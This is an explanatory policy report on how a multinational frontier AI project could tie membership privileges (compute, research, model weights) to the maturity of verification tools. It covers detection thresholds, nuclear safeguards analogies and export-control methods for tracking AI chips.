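# Opening membership privileges in a joint AI project as verification technology matures

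## Tiered membership in a joint AI project and the idea of waiting for verification

A joint frontier AI project is an effort by several governments to build the most capable AI systems through an organization they jointly own or oversee. Private companies now do nearly all of this work. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, observed that no international body was running a frontier effort and that no national government was publicly known to be running one. As of December 2026, no joint project is operating, but one is being set up. According to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), a communiqué from the French presidency, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative with the European Commission on December 2. It will pool public computing capacity and private investment in a research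 lab. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that initial funding is over €1 billion and that operations will start in the second quarter of 2027.

A billion euros is small compared with the cost of a single leading computing cluster, which Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, projected at $10.8 billion in 2027 and $20.6 billion in 2028. They argue for pooling money because training a model has a very large fixed cost, however many people use the result, and several mid-sized economies could together pay what none of them could afford alone. The cost of running a finished model rises with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own use.

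Agreeing on how to share a joint project's costs does not settle what each member receives. The other members may be unwilling to give a copy of the finished model to a state that helped pay for a data center. Some designs therefore sort states into membership tiers, each with a fixed set of privileges and duties.

### Intelsat for AGI

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note from the research group Forethought, contains one of the most concrete designs for a joint AI project. The design is modeled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites in the 1960s. The project would aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Forethought defines as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task a human can do, and do it more cheaply. Forethought expects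 many of the specifics to be wrong, but includes them to give people something definite to criticize. This level of detail also makes the plan a good running example.

| Group | Who belongs | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Founding members | The US, UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany | 67% of the equity (52% for the US, 15% for the other eight together), with votes and profits to match; project data centers on their territory; parts of the encrypted model weights; the right to buy frontier chips |
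| Later members | Governments, economic areas and very large companies that buy equity and accept the rules | Up to 23% of the equity in total, with profits to match; for countries only, votes and the right to buy frontier chips |
| Non-members in good standing | Countries that have verifiably not tried to train very large models without permission, and have not attacked members | 10% of the equity in total; paid access to some of the project's models; trade in AI products; pledges to respect their sovereignty |
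| Countries not in good standing | Those that fail either test | Exclusion from AI-related trade |

"Very large" means above 10^27 floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that make up a training run. A chip such as Nvidia's H100 performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 of these a second in practice, so 100,000 of them would take nine or ten months to reach that threshold. Members may exceed the threshold only with the project's approval and under oversight to confirm that they are not building AI that could automate AI research.

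Forethought wants China to join, and leaves Taiwan out of the founding group partly to make that more likely. The plan therefore has to work for applicants that the founders do not trust. Members vote on whether a non-member is in good standing. This counts as a major decision, which requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The US holds 52% of the votes, so it can block any such decision. The nine founders together hold 67%, just over two-thirds, so they can pass one without votes from later members.

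### Compute, research and weights

Apart from money and votes, membership could give a state any of three things that bear directly on its ability to build or use advanced AI:

- **Compute** is computing power, either time in the project's own data centers or permission to buy advanced chips and run them at home.
- **Research** is what the project's scientists learn: algorithms, training methods, the results of experiments.
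- **Weights** are the numbers that a model acquires in training. Whoever has them has the model, and can run it or train it further.

A project might grant these privileges separately because some are easier to revoke than others. The members can cut off access to a shared data center immediately. A state can keep using chips it has bought and installed unless the members have a way to disable them. The members cannot take back research results they have shared, and a good algorithm makes the recipient's existing chips more productive. A copy of the model weights takes up very little space, can be used without further help from the project, and cannot be recalled once it has left.

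CFG's *Building CERN for AI*, a think tank's plan for a European-led lab, divides membership privileges into two tiers. Full members would vote and have access to the models that need the strictest security. Partial members would get cloud-based products and foundational research that is not sensitive, so they could use a model without possessing its weights. CFG worries that sensitive technology might otherwise reach geopolitical competitors. Separating the privileges would also allow more states to join. If membership came as one package, its entry conditions would have to be strict enough to protect the weights, which would shut out states that could safely have had the rest.

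### Declared and undeclared compute

Each of these privileges would come with promises, such as staying under the training threshold or using imported chips only for approved work. Verification means gathering evidence that shows whether a party is keeping such promises. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out what verification would require for large-scale computing, which it defines as thousands of high-end AI chips running for several months.

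Their framework begins with declarations, in which a party states what chips and data centers it has and what it does with them. The verifier then checks that the declared uses comply with the rules and that there are no undeclared uses.

Each job has two parts. Suppose a member reports three data centers and one new model, trained with 4 × 10^26 FLOP. The verifier needs to know that the model came from the reported training run, and that the model and its training data meet the agreed rules. It also needs to know that the three data centers ran no other large computation, and that there is no fourth data center. Satellite images might help find a fourth data center, but they show almost nothing about what the chips in the other three were computing.

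A cheat needs only one gap. Baker and colleagues therefore reckon that the detection probability of the whole system, its chance of catching a given violation, is roughly that of its weakest check. If three of the four checks would each catch a violation 95% of the time and the last only 30% of the time, a sensible cheat goes for the last one, and the system is worth about 30%. (They note an exception, for a party that spreads small violations across several checks.)

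Baker and colleagues describe six layers of evidence, each of which could in principle cover all four checks by itself: security features built into AI chips, network taps that read the data passing between chips, analog sensors that measure quantities such as power draw, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. The last three depend on people and could offer some assurance with relatively little preparation. How much assurance is unclear, since it depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. Frontier models have taken large teams, which helps these methods. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini listed 1,254. Baker and colleagues also warn that automating AI development could shrink those numbers and weaken these methods.

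Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the three technical layers until research and infrastructure have made substantial progress. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) sound more hopeful in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They found that existing hardware is enough to verify some agreements, and that verifying rules on data centers looks possible within a few years. But that forecast assumes serious efforts, including purpose-built devices in data centers and a shared facility that all sides have checked. The two groups differ more in tone than in substance, since neither expects the technical tools to be developed without funding.

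### Good conduct and the means to see it

A readiness condition is a rule that a privilege opens only when a named verification capability is ready for use, such as a reliable way of confirming that exported chips are where their owner reports them to be. It is easily confused with a conduct condition, which requires the applicant to have behaved well. An applicant can meet a conduct condition through its own choices, but it cannot meet a readiness condition by behaving well, because the verification technology has to be ready first.

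Forethought's "good standing" condition concerns a country's conduct, but it also depends on whether verification is ready, because the country must *verifiably* not have tried to train a model above the threshold. If nobody can rule out hidden data centers, then on a strict reading no country with access to enough chips qualifies. In practice, the members would vote on whatever they had, which might be intelligence reports or little more than diplomatic feeling.

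A little probability shows why conduct cannot stand in for readiness. Let *p* be the chance, in the members' eyes, that an applicant is secretly breaking the rules, and let *d* be the detection probability. The members look and find nothing. Leaving false alarms aside, the chance that the applicant is cheating is now

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

Suppose the initial probability *p* that an applicant is cheating is 20%. If the checks would catch a cheat 90% of the time, a clean result lowers *p* to about 2%. If they would catch one only 10% of the time, it lowers *p* to about 18%. With no means of detection, *p* stays at 20%, however long the clean record grows. These numbers are illustrative, but the pattern holds for others: a clean record is stronger evidence of compliance when the checks are more likely to catch cheating.

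An applicant's conduct and the maturity of verification technology are not entirely separate, because a monitoring device that works in the laboratory is still useless until the applicant lets inspectors install it. A fair rule would count refusal against the applicant, but not the lack of a working device, which the applicant did nothing to cause.

### The case for waiting and the case against

The argument for a readiness condition is that no member should receive a privilege until others can check how it is used. This matters most where a mistake is permanent. If the members hand over model weights in the hope that monitoring will catch up, and it doesn't, they cannot undo the transfer. Baker and colleagues point out that states may be unwilling to limit their own AI work if they cannot trust others to do the same, so even an honest state's promise may fail to reassure others if nobody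 can check it. A published condition could also be kinder to applicants than a private vote, because it tells them what the obstacle is. It also gives members who want a larger project a reason to fund the work of removing that obstacle.

The case against waiting is that applicants would be held back by slow progress on technology they do not control. A state can fund research or offer its data centers for a trial, but it cannot make a foreign chip designer adopt a security feature. Baker and colleagues found that, as of early 2025, most of the specific research problems on their list were getting little or no work. They counted $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of verification devices, and an expected $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for hardware mechanisms more broadly. These sums are tiny compared with the price of a single training cluster, and an applicant whose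 entry depended on this technology could wait a long time.

The states best placed to speed up verification work may also have the least reason to do so. In a plan like Forethought's, the founders would have their chips and their parts of the weights from the start, and each new member would dilute their influence. They could underfund the verification work and then truthfully say that the tools are not ready.

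An applicant's circumstances also change while it waits. Abecassis and colleagues say a country without frontier AI of its own must choose between dependency and weakness. It can rely on foreign systems that their owners may restrict or cut off, or it can use less AI and fall behind. A long wait might also drive applicants to build a rival project, which is one of the threats Forethought imagines excluded states making. Baker and colleagues expect violations to get easier over time as chips become more plentiful and algorithms more efficient. A verification tool that is good enough in one year may therefore not be good enough three years later, and an applicant could face a higher standard than when it applied.

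These objections do not defeat the rule for model weights, where the harm from opening access too early is hardest to undo. They are stronger against making states wait for something like cloud access, which the project can switch off.

None of the accession designs examined here contains a full readiness condition. Forethought's plan comes close in its use of the word "verifiably" and in its handling of model weights. The project would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders "if technically feasible", so that only two-thirds of the founders acting together could unlock the model. This arrangement depends on the state of a technology, but the technology protects the founders from one another, and Forethought does not tie anyone's admission to it. CFG's tiers depend on trust, payment and conduct, with penalties up to expulsion for passing on technology without permission. Enforcing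 those penalties requires someone to detect the transfer. CFG also proposes "if-then" triggers that would tighten the lab's governance as AI reached set levels of capability. These would be very nearly a readiness condition if they were tied to levels of verification capability instead and opened privileges rather than adding controls. Plans for a staged international agreement include another element, later stages that rely on stronger checks. The rule under discussion combines these elements, and no government or research group has yet had to defend it as a whole.

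## How much checking each privilege needs

A readiness condition must be specific enough for people to tell whether a given technology meets it. It has five parts: the privilege, the claim a verifier must check, how likely the checks must be to detect a violation, how quickly they must detect it, and what the project withdraws after a violation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a member may import 50,000 advanced AI chips once the project can confirm that imported chips stay at their declared sites. If 5,000 chips are removed, the checks must have at least an 80% chance of detecting it within 60 days. After a violation, the project stops deliveries and closes the member's accounts. The condition specifies 5,000 chips because otherwise the verifier would have to notice every missing chip, which no system could do. It specifies 60 days because otherwise an 80% chance could mean 80% over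 ten years, by which time the chips would be obsolete.

Nuclear inspectors already use rules like this. The IAEA, the international agency that checks that civilian nuclear material stays out of weapons, defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. The "conversion time" is how long a state would need to turn the material it has into metal bomb parts. This is 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. The faster the conversion, the sooner inspectors need to notice a loss. The agency can set a target for each state, such as a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period.

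In a joint project like Intelsat for AGI, the significant quantity might be a training run of 10^27 FLOP, the size above which members need permission. The conversion time depends on how many chips a cheat can gather. A run of that size would take nine or ten months on 100,000 H100s and about 29 days on a million. Inspectors who take six months to find a hidden data center could still stop the run on the smaller cluster, but the larger one would have finished months earlier. Stolen model weights have almost no conversion time, because the thief only has to load them onto some chips.

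### Detection in time to respond

Paul Nitze, who negotiated over intermediate-range missiles for the United States in the 1980s, defined "effective verification" as the ability to detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively" and so deny the other side its benefit, according to New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) gives much the same test for the treaties that the United States has judged verifiable. Under this standard, members of a joint AI project can tolerate missing small violations, but verification fails if it detects a large one too late.

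What counts as significant is a political judgment. The foreword to Allan Krass's 1985 book on verification warns that disagreements about checking often conceal disagreements about whether arms control is desirable. A member that wants to keep applicants out could similarly hide that motive by always asking for a little more certainty.

The time available to respond can also shrink. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier development between two countries, one of them six months ahead. If the follower secretly resumes work on the first day of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up with the halted leader. If it starts a year into the pause, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7, because both countries keep adding chips during the pause. Inspectors who take ten months to find the secret program would therefore be in time if it started on the first day,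 but too late if it started a year into the pause. Gan's numbers come from an illustrative scenario, but the mechanism doesn't depend on them. Where compute keeps growing, a readiness condition with a fixed detection time gets weaker every year unless the members revise it.

### When cheating stops paying

A simple calculation gives a starting point for how high the detection probability should be. Let *g* be what a state gains by cheating, *L* the penalty if the members catch it, and *p* now the detection probability. The payoff from honest behavior is zero.

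Suppose first that the members can take the gain back. A cheat then keeps *g* if nobody notices and loses *L* if somebody does, so on average cheating is worth

(1 − *p*)*g* − *pL*.

This is below zero, and cheating doesn't pay, when

*p* > *g*/(*g* + *L*).

If the members cannot take the gain back, the cheat has *g* either way, and cheating is worth *g* − *pL*. Now checking deters only when

*p* > *g*/*L*.

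A probability cannot be higher than 1, so no amount of checking is enough once *g* exceeds *L*. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft of a monitoring design, takes this second rule from computer security, where it applies to an adversary that will cheat only if it expects not to be caught.

Many real cases fall in between. A state that diverts chips and trains a model may lose the chips when the members find out, but keep the model. If a cheat that the members catch still keeps a share *k* of its gain, the threshold becomes

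*p* > *g*/(*L* + (1 − *k*)*g*).

| Gain *g* | Penalty *L* | Cheat forfeits the gain | Cheat keeps half | Cheat keeps everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 44% | 57% | 80% |
| 6 | 5 | 55% | 75% | Impossible |

These numbers are illustrative and their units are arbitrary, but they show how much harder the verifier's job becomes as the cheat keeps more. Checking can deter cheating only if what the cheat keeps is worth less than the penalty. Early detection makes a timely response more likely and often reduces how much the cheat keeps.

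Time also affects the calculation through *p*. Suppose repeated checks, such as random audits of work records, have a 10% chance each month of exposing a continuing violation. The chance of having exposed it reaches 47% after six months, which is enough for the 44% threshold, and passes 80% after sixteen months.

A detection probability high enough to deter cheating may still leave the members badly protected. In Gan's example, a successful secret advance is worth 3.2 to a country, cooperation 2.5 and an open race 1.0. That makes *g* 0.7 and *L* 1.5, so a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. But at that level, a country that cheats anyway would go undetected 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, and on Gan's assumptions neither country would pay for more than about 1.7 times as much. The members would therefore need to decide whether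 they want checks that make cheating unattractive to a calculating government or more expensive checks that would probably stop a reckless one.

The members must also be willing to impose the penalty. In Gan's model, countries restart their own programs after discovering a violation only because they are assumed to be better off doing so than waiting. A project that depends on a member's money might hesitate to expel it, and a state that expects this hesitation will put a lower value on *L*.

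Much of *L* would consist of other privileges. A member that relies on the project's models and computing time has a lot to lose, which is a reason to open revocable privileges early. Losing an account would matter little to a member that already has its own copy of the model.

### Five ways to use a model or a chip

**Use through an interface** is the easiest privilege to withdraw. The project runs the model on its own machines and sends back answers, so it can record every request and close an account within minutes. But users keep the answers, and with enough of them can train an imitation of the model, a technique called distillation. Mahmood (2026), in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, lists distillation among the methods Chinese developers have used to keep up. *Plan A*, AI Futures Project's proposal for a US–China agreement to slow AI development, treats how much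 capability a user can extract this way as an open question. The project therefore has to check who is using the model and why, and whether anyone is collecting answers on a large scale.

Members would also want to verify what the project gives them. Baker and colleagues include rules requiring a developer to share a particular model, or its best one, with other countries. A state that pays for the project's best model would want evidence that the answers it receives don't come from a weaker one.

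**Computing time at a project site** lets a member run its own jobs on machines that the project guards. The project needs to check that the job that ran was the one the member declared. If the checks fail, the project has a crude fallback. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that an operator can cut the power to every chip in a building from a single point. Forethought would give the leaders of all the founding members access to kill switches at the project's data centers. Cutting the power doesn't recover results the member has already taken home, so the project could lower *k* by holding a newly trained model on site until it has checked the training run.

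**Chips on the member's soil** are much harder to check. The project must know that the chips are where the member reports them to be, that they do only declared work, and that the member has no undeclared compute elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work into keeping monitored chips within the rules, steering new chips into monitored buildings, and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the compute needed for dangerous AI falls. Satellite surveillance is reliable for data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. The 5,000 missing chips in the hypothetical import rule would fall below that threshold, so satellites alone could not satisfy the rule.

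Unless the project can disable the chips remotely, a member that commits a violation loses only future deliveries, and the threshold is closer to *g*/*L* than to *g*/(*g* + *L*).

**Weights in a jointly guarded site** let a member work with the model itself, and perhaps adapt it to its own needs, inside a building that several states protect. The project can end this access at any time, but doing so won't undo a theft that has already happened. The main claim to verify is therefore that nobody has copied the weights or opened a way to copy them. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, suggest that rivals could work together on ways for outsiders to confirm that a site is secure without seeing the weights, much as nuclear inspectors examine sensitive plants. AI Futures Project also leaves open whether governments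 will be able to tell early on that they can prevent weight theft. Even a good detection rate would help little, because the copy may be abroad by the time an alarm goes off.

**A full copy of the weights** needs the most checking. The state could return one copy and keep another, and no inspection could establish that it had kept none. The members would also have to check every later use of the model, including retraining it and passing it on. Most of the methods Baker and colleagues describe suit large-scale computing, while a state might need far fewer chips to run a finished model for one harmful purpose. They think chip security features and network taps might still work at this smaller scale, for example by keeping the weights encrypted so that only approved chips could unlock them. They doubt that whistleblowers and interviews would be dependable, because so few people would need to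 know about the work. Analog sensors would also be less reliable, since a small job could fall within their margin of error.

A full copy raises *g*, lowers *p* and, by making the member less dependent on the project, lowers *L*. A readiness condition could still govern its release if only approved chips could run it. Otherwise the members would be relying on trust. Once equally good models are available to everyone, a state gains little from misusing an old one, so *g* may be small enough for the members to release it without much checking.

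### Three kinds of research

Research doesn't fit on this scale because its value depends so much on its topic. In testimony to a US congressional commission on China, Lohn (2026) listed training algorithms and tacit know-how as targets for theft alongside weights and chips. The project cannot take research back, so the forfeiture formula does not apply, and pieces of research differ mainly in the size of *g*.

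Safety findings often have the smallest *g*. For example, Bucknall and colleagues recall that in the early 1960s the US gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorized nuclear detonation. This made both sides safer, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing much about the weapons. AI safety research is not always so easy to separate from capabilities research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, made models better behaved but also more capable. A project would have to review each finding for other uses before releasing it.

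Evaluation methods, the tests that measure what a model can do and how it behaves, sometimes contain secrets. A serious test of whether a model could help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon draws on knowledge that governments protect, and a test of cyberattacks on a country's power grid may require a description of the grid. Bucknall and colleagues consider evaluations harder for rivals to share than verification research or common safety procedures, though they don't advise against trying. One compromise is to share the general method and the format for reporting results, but withhold the dangerous questions.

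Access to training methods is the most valuable privilege. In Gan's scenario, ideas spreading from the leader account for 81% of the follower's progress at the start. That figure follows from the model's assumptions and nobody has measured it, but it suggests why a leading country might guard its methods as closely as its chips.

Monitoring chips would not solve this problem. Suppose the project shares a method that cuts the compute needed for a given level of capability to a quarter. A member then declares a training run of 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, below the threshold of 10^27, and gets a model that would previously have needed 10^27. The declaration is true, and a perfect record of the member's chip use would confirm it. If the member also has a secret project, that project now needs only a quarter as many chips, so its data center is harder to find.

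Inspectors who could read the code might recognize the method, but they could not easily tell whether the member had learned it from the project or worked it out independently. They also would not see an engineer explaining it to colleagues at a military laboratory. In a reply to readers, AI Futures Project says that algorithms, unlike compute, would spread to covert projects, which is partly why Plan A restricts algorithmic progress more heavily than the number of chips.

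Under Plan A, participants would also let each other see nearly all their AI research, including training code, model designs and experimental results, but not the weights. A post on the AI blog Planned Obsolescence argues that this would make it almost trivial to check whether a company was following an agreed training practice, because outsiders could simply look. The post concedes that the companies would lose most of their trade secrets and the US would give up much of its lead over China. Research sharing would then be part of the verification system instead of a reward for passing it. A joint project could borrow the idea by giving training methods only to members that open their own laboratories in return. It still could not see into laboratories that a member had kept secret, and those laboratories could use everything the project shared.

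| Access | Claim to verify | What the project can withdraw | What a cheat keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use through an interface | Approved people use the model for approved purposes and do not collect answers to train a copy | All further use | Answers already received |
| Computing time at a project site | The job that ran is the job the member declared | Further time, and results still on site | Results already taken home |
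| Chips on the member's soil | The chips are at their declared sites and do only declared work; the member has no undeclared compute | Future deliveries | The chips, and models trained on them |
| Weights in a jointly guarded site | Nobody has copied the weights or weakened the site's security | All further use, if no copy has left | The model, if a copy has left |
| A full copy of the weights | Every copy runs only where and how the member agreed, with no forbidden retraining or transfer | Updates and technical help | The model |
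| Safety findings | Before release: the finding adds little to capabilities | Future findings | The finding |
| Evaluation methods | Before release: the method reveals no weapons or security secrets | Future methods | The method |
| Training methods | The member uses the method only for agreed purposes, including at sites it has not declared | Future methods | The method, and what its staff have learned |

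### Limits of the calculation

Nobody has measured most of the detection probabilities in these formulas, since many of the tools do not exist yet. Even after decades of inspections, the IAEA calls deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable", though it expects better detection to deter more.

The available figures can be misleading. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, AI Futures Project estimates that the US and China could track down 98.5% of existing AI chips. That is the share of chips they could find, not their chance of catching a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a world total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, so the missing 1.5% would be about 300,000. If each performed like an H100, those chips could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP, the violation the two countries would worry about most, in a little over three months.

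Chip smuggling provides a rare chance to compare these thresholds with real events. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and press investigations provide evidence for nearly 300,000. That is about 45% of the median estimate, less than a fifth of the highest and roughly all of the lowest. If we use 45% as a rough stand-in for *p*, it just passes the 44% threshold in the first row of the illustrative table and falls well short of 80%. The range is too wide for either comparison to tell us much, and an indictment may come long after the chips were put to use.

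Checks may also detect a problem without proving that anyone cheated. *A system overview* notes that a failed check on a record might result from cheating, a software error or a stray cosmic ray. If states can pass off violations as malfunctions, the effective *p* is the chance of detecting a violation multiplied by the chance that the members then agree on what happened. If checks catch 80% of violations and members act on 60% of those, *p* is only 48%. Punishing every anomaly would be no better, because it would also punish honest members and give them less reason to stay honest. If a compliant state faces a 10% chance of a false conviction, then with *g* = 4 and *L* = 5 the threshold for *p* rises from 44% to 50%, even if a convicted cheater forfeits its gain.

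The biggest difficulty is a state that expects cheating to give it a decisive advantage. If it succeeds, the other members may be in no position to penalize it, and *L* loses its meaning. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives a more optimistic assessment. It assumes that an uncontrolled race carries about a 10% chance of catastrophe, and calculates that a state would need to put its odds of winning by defection at three to one before defecting looked rational. The paper finds it plausible that hardware-based monitoring could expose a violation soon enough to make such confidence very unlikely. But this depends on leaders who accept its estimate of the danger. A government that thinks catastrophe unlikely, or cares mostly about not coming second, would defect at worse odds.

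For a joint project, *g* should include any advantage a state gets from other members' restraint, as well as what it hopes to build in secret. In a discussion on the AI Futures Project's blog, a reader objected that China would gain from signing Plan A and running a covert program even if the program failed, because the agreement itself would slow the US.

Finally, the members may learn little about whether a model is safe from a true claim about it. Baker and colleagues separate checking that a developer followed a technical rule from working out whether the rule addresses the danger, and treat the second question as unsolved. A verifier might confirm that a model used fewer than 10^27 FLOP in training and scored below the agreed limit on a weapons test. The model could still be dangerous if better training methods had made the compute limit too high, or if the test had missed a dangerous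 ability. A project could therefore meet its readiness condition and still open access to a model it should have kept closed.

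## What declarations and export-control tools can support now

American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, and the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already tries to control who gets them. BIS approves some buyers, refuses others, and then tries to find out whether the approved ones kept their promises. A joint AI project would have to do this too, as part of a larger problem, and could borrow BIS's tools today.

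*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes methods that could be running within about a year. Visits, video inspections and signal timing help establish where a chip is, and company records help establish who has it. The main method for checking how the chip is used is to compare the customer's stated purpose with its line of business. The evidence gets weaker as the verifier moves from the chip's location to its owner to its use.

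### Declarations and customer checks

A chip export begins with declarations about who the buyer is, where the chips will go and what they are for. The seller can compare these with public records. Avellar suggests that exporters use specialized software to search corporate filings for hidden links to companies on the US government's restricted lists.

Smugglers plan for such checks. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a pattern in which a shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them to China, after which the shell company disappears. Its papers may have been in order at the time of sale.

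A buyer's line of business can sometimes suggest smuggling. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that smugglers sent more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, to Russia over six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company. But a drug company can have legitimate uses for AI chips, so the buyer's business alone would have justified little more than a few questions.

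*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate data to trace three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reached users in China. The routes involved purchases by universities, shipments through Southeast Asia, and the ownership structure behind a $4.6 billion chip importer. The work shows that outsiders can reconstruct a good deal from records without access to anyone's data center, though by then the chips have arrived.

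In a joint project the applicant is a government, so nobody doubts its identity. The project would instead have to check the companies, universities and agencies that use the government's share. It could ask the government to vouch for them, but the government's own promises need checking too.

### Inspections in person and by video

Inspectors can visit a data center and compare the chips in the racks with the owner's declaration. Avellar considers these visits effective but expensive, and would reserve them for high-risk exports. Inspectors don't have to check every chip, though, and simple arithmetic shows how much they can learn from a small sample.

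The hypothetical import rule described earlier demands at least an 80% chance of noticing within 60 days that 5,000 of 50,000 chips are missing. An inspector could test this by picking serial numbers at random from the register and asking to see each chip. With a tenth of the chips missing, each pick has a 90% chance of landing on a chip that is still there. The chance that *n* picked chips are all still there is therefore about 0.9^*n*, which falls below 20% at the sixteenth pick, so checking 16 chips every 60 days would satisfy the rule. If only 500 chips were missing, the inspector would need to check 161.

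This assumes that the operator can't fool the inspector. An operator could put copied labels on broken chips, so each chip should also prove its identity electronically. Visits also need to come at short notice. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that a bill now before Congress would require only "periodic" audits, which might give an operator time to move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. Members of a joint project would have to agree in advance to these short-notice visits.

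Video inspections, in which an auditor tells someone on site where to point the camera, cost less. Avellar warns that the operator could stage the scene or generate the footage with AI. He suggests running automated location checks all the time and adding a video call or visit when something looks wrong.

### Locating a chip by timing its replies

Ping-based location verification measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a challenge. The chip signs its reply with a secret key that only it should have, and the server measures the delay. Because no signal can travel faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

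distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time / 2.

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip's reply reaches the server 10 milliseconds after the server sends a request, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km. It may be much closer, because slow equipment, indirect cables and the time the chip takes to sign its reply all add delay. A cheater might use a faster radio link, which can approach 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious verifier would conclude only that the chip is within 1,500 km.

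Suppose a member declares a data center near Kuala Lumpur, and the project runs a server in Singapore, roughly 300 km away. If the chip's reply takes 6 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 km of Singapore, or 900 km on the cautious assumption. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there. It could still be in another building in Malaysia, or in Indonesia.

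More servers, placed closer to the chips, would narrow the area. But even confirming that a chip is within 20 miles (32 km) of a server requires a complete reply in about a third of a millisecond. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that 20 miles is about the best precision the method can achieve. The method cannot reliably tell neighboring data centers apart. If a member moved 5,000 chips across a city, the replies might look the same. Timing could therefore support a condition that chips stay within a country or region, but the hypothetical rule about declared sites would also need inspections.

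The method is cheap by industry standards. According to Transformer, IAPS estimates that the necessary software update might cost Nvidia less than $1 million, and that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 each per year. The servers would therefore cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. A demonstration with Nvidia's H100 chips used ordinary rented cloud servers, which suggests the system might need little new equipment.

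Timing has weaknesses that better server coverage won't fix. Avellar notes that the method gives little information during shipping and storage, when chips can't respond. According to Transformer, this is when smuggling typically happens. The project could treat a long silence as a warning, but some chips will be silent because they are broken or waiting for a building to open. To track chips in transit, US authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some shipments at high risk of diversion, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

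The other weakness is the secret key. If a cheater extracts it, a computer near the trusted server can answer for a chip thousands of kilometers away. An earlier paper, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, describes timing as harder to fake than satellite positioning, though less precise. Timing may be enough against a smuggler, but a state trying to break a joint project's rules can spend far more on attacking a chip. Voltgrid News reports that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted location.

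On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud companies based outside the US that rent out its chips would have to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that produces signed reports of a chip's identity and location. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. Martin (2026) notes in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the tool is free. At the time, it covered just over 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide. According to Voltgrid News, the signed reports work only on Nvidia's two newest chip families, Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

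A joint project would also have to decide who sees the results. With Fleet Intelligence, the results go to the data center's operator and, through audits, to BIS. Other governments would depend on the US to share them. Chinese authorities have raised questions about the security of Nvidia's chips, and an applicant might reasonably refuse a tracking system that one rival member controlled. A project could avoid this problem by running the trusted servers jointly and giving every member the same records.

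### CSET's comparison of methods

In October 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET published *Tracking AI Chips*, which compares five kinds of method for finding out where exported chips are: visits, inspections in which the owner mails something in, video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation. Geolocation includes timing, satellite positioning, and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to. Feldgoise explains the results to Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*

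CSET assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based location verification met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. CSET recommends that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets all four.

The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two methods that qualified, inspections and timing. In each one, they modeled what a method would cost and how many diverted chips it would be expected to find. Inspections never found more chips per dollar than timing. CSET still sees inspections as a useful supplement, especially for following up a suspicious reply.

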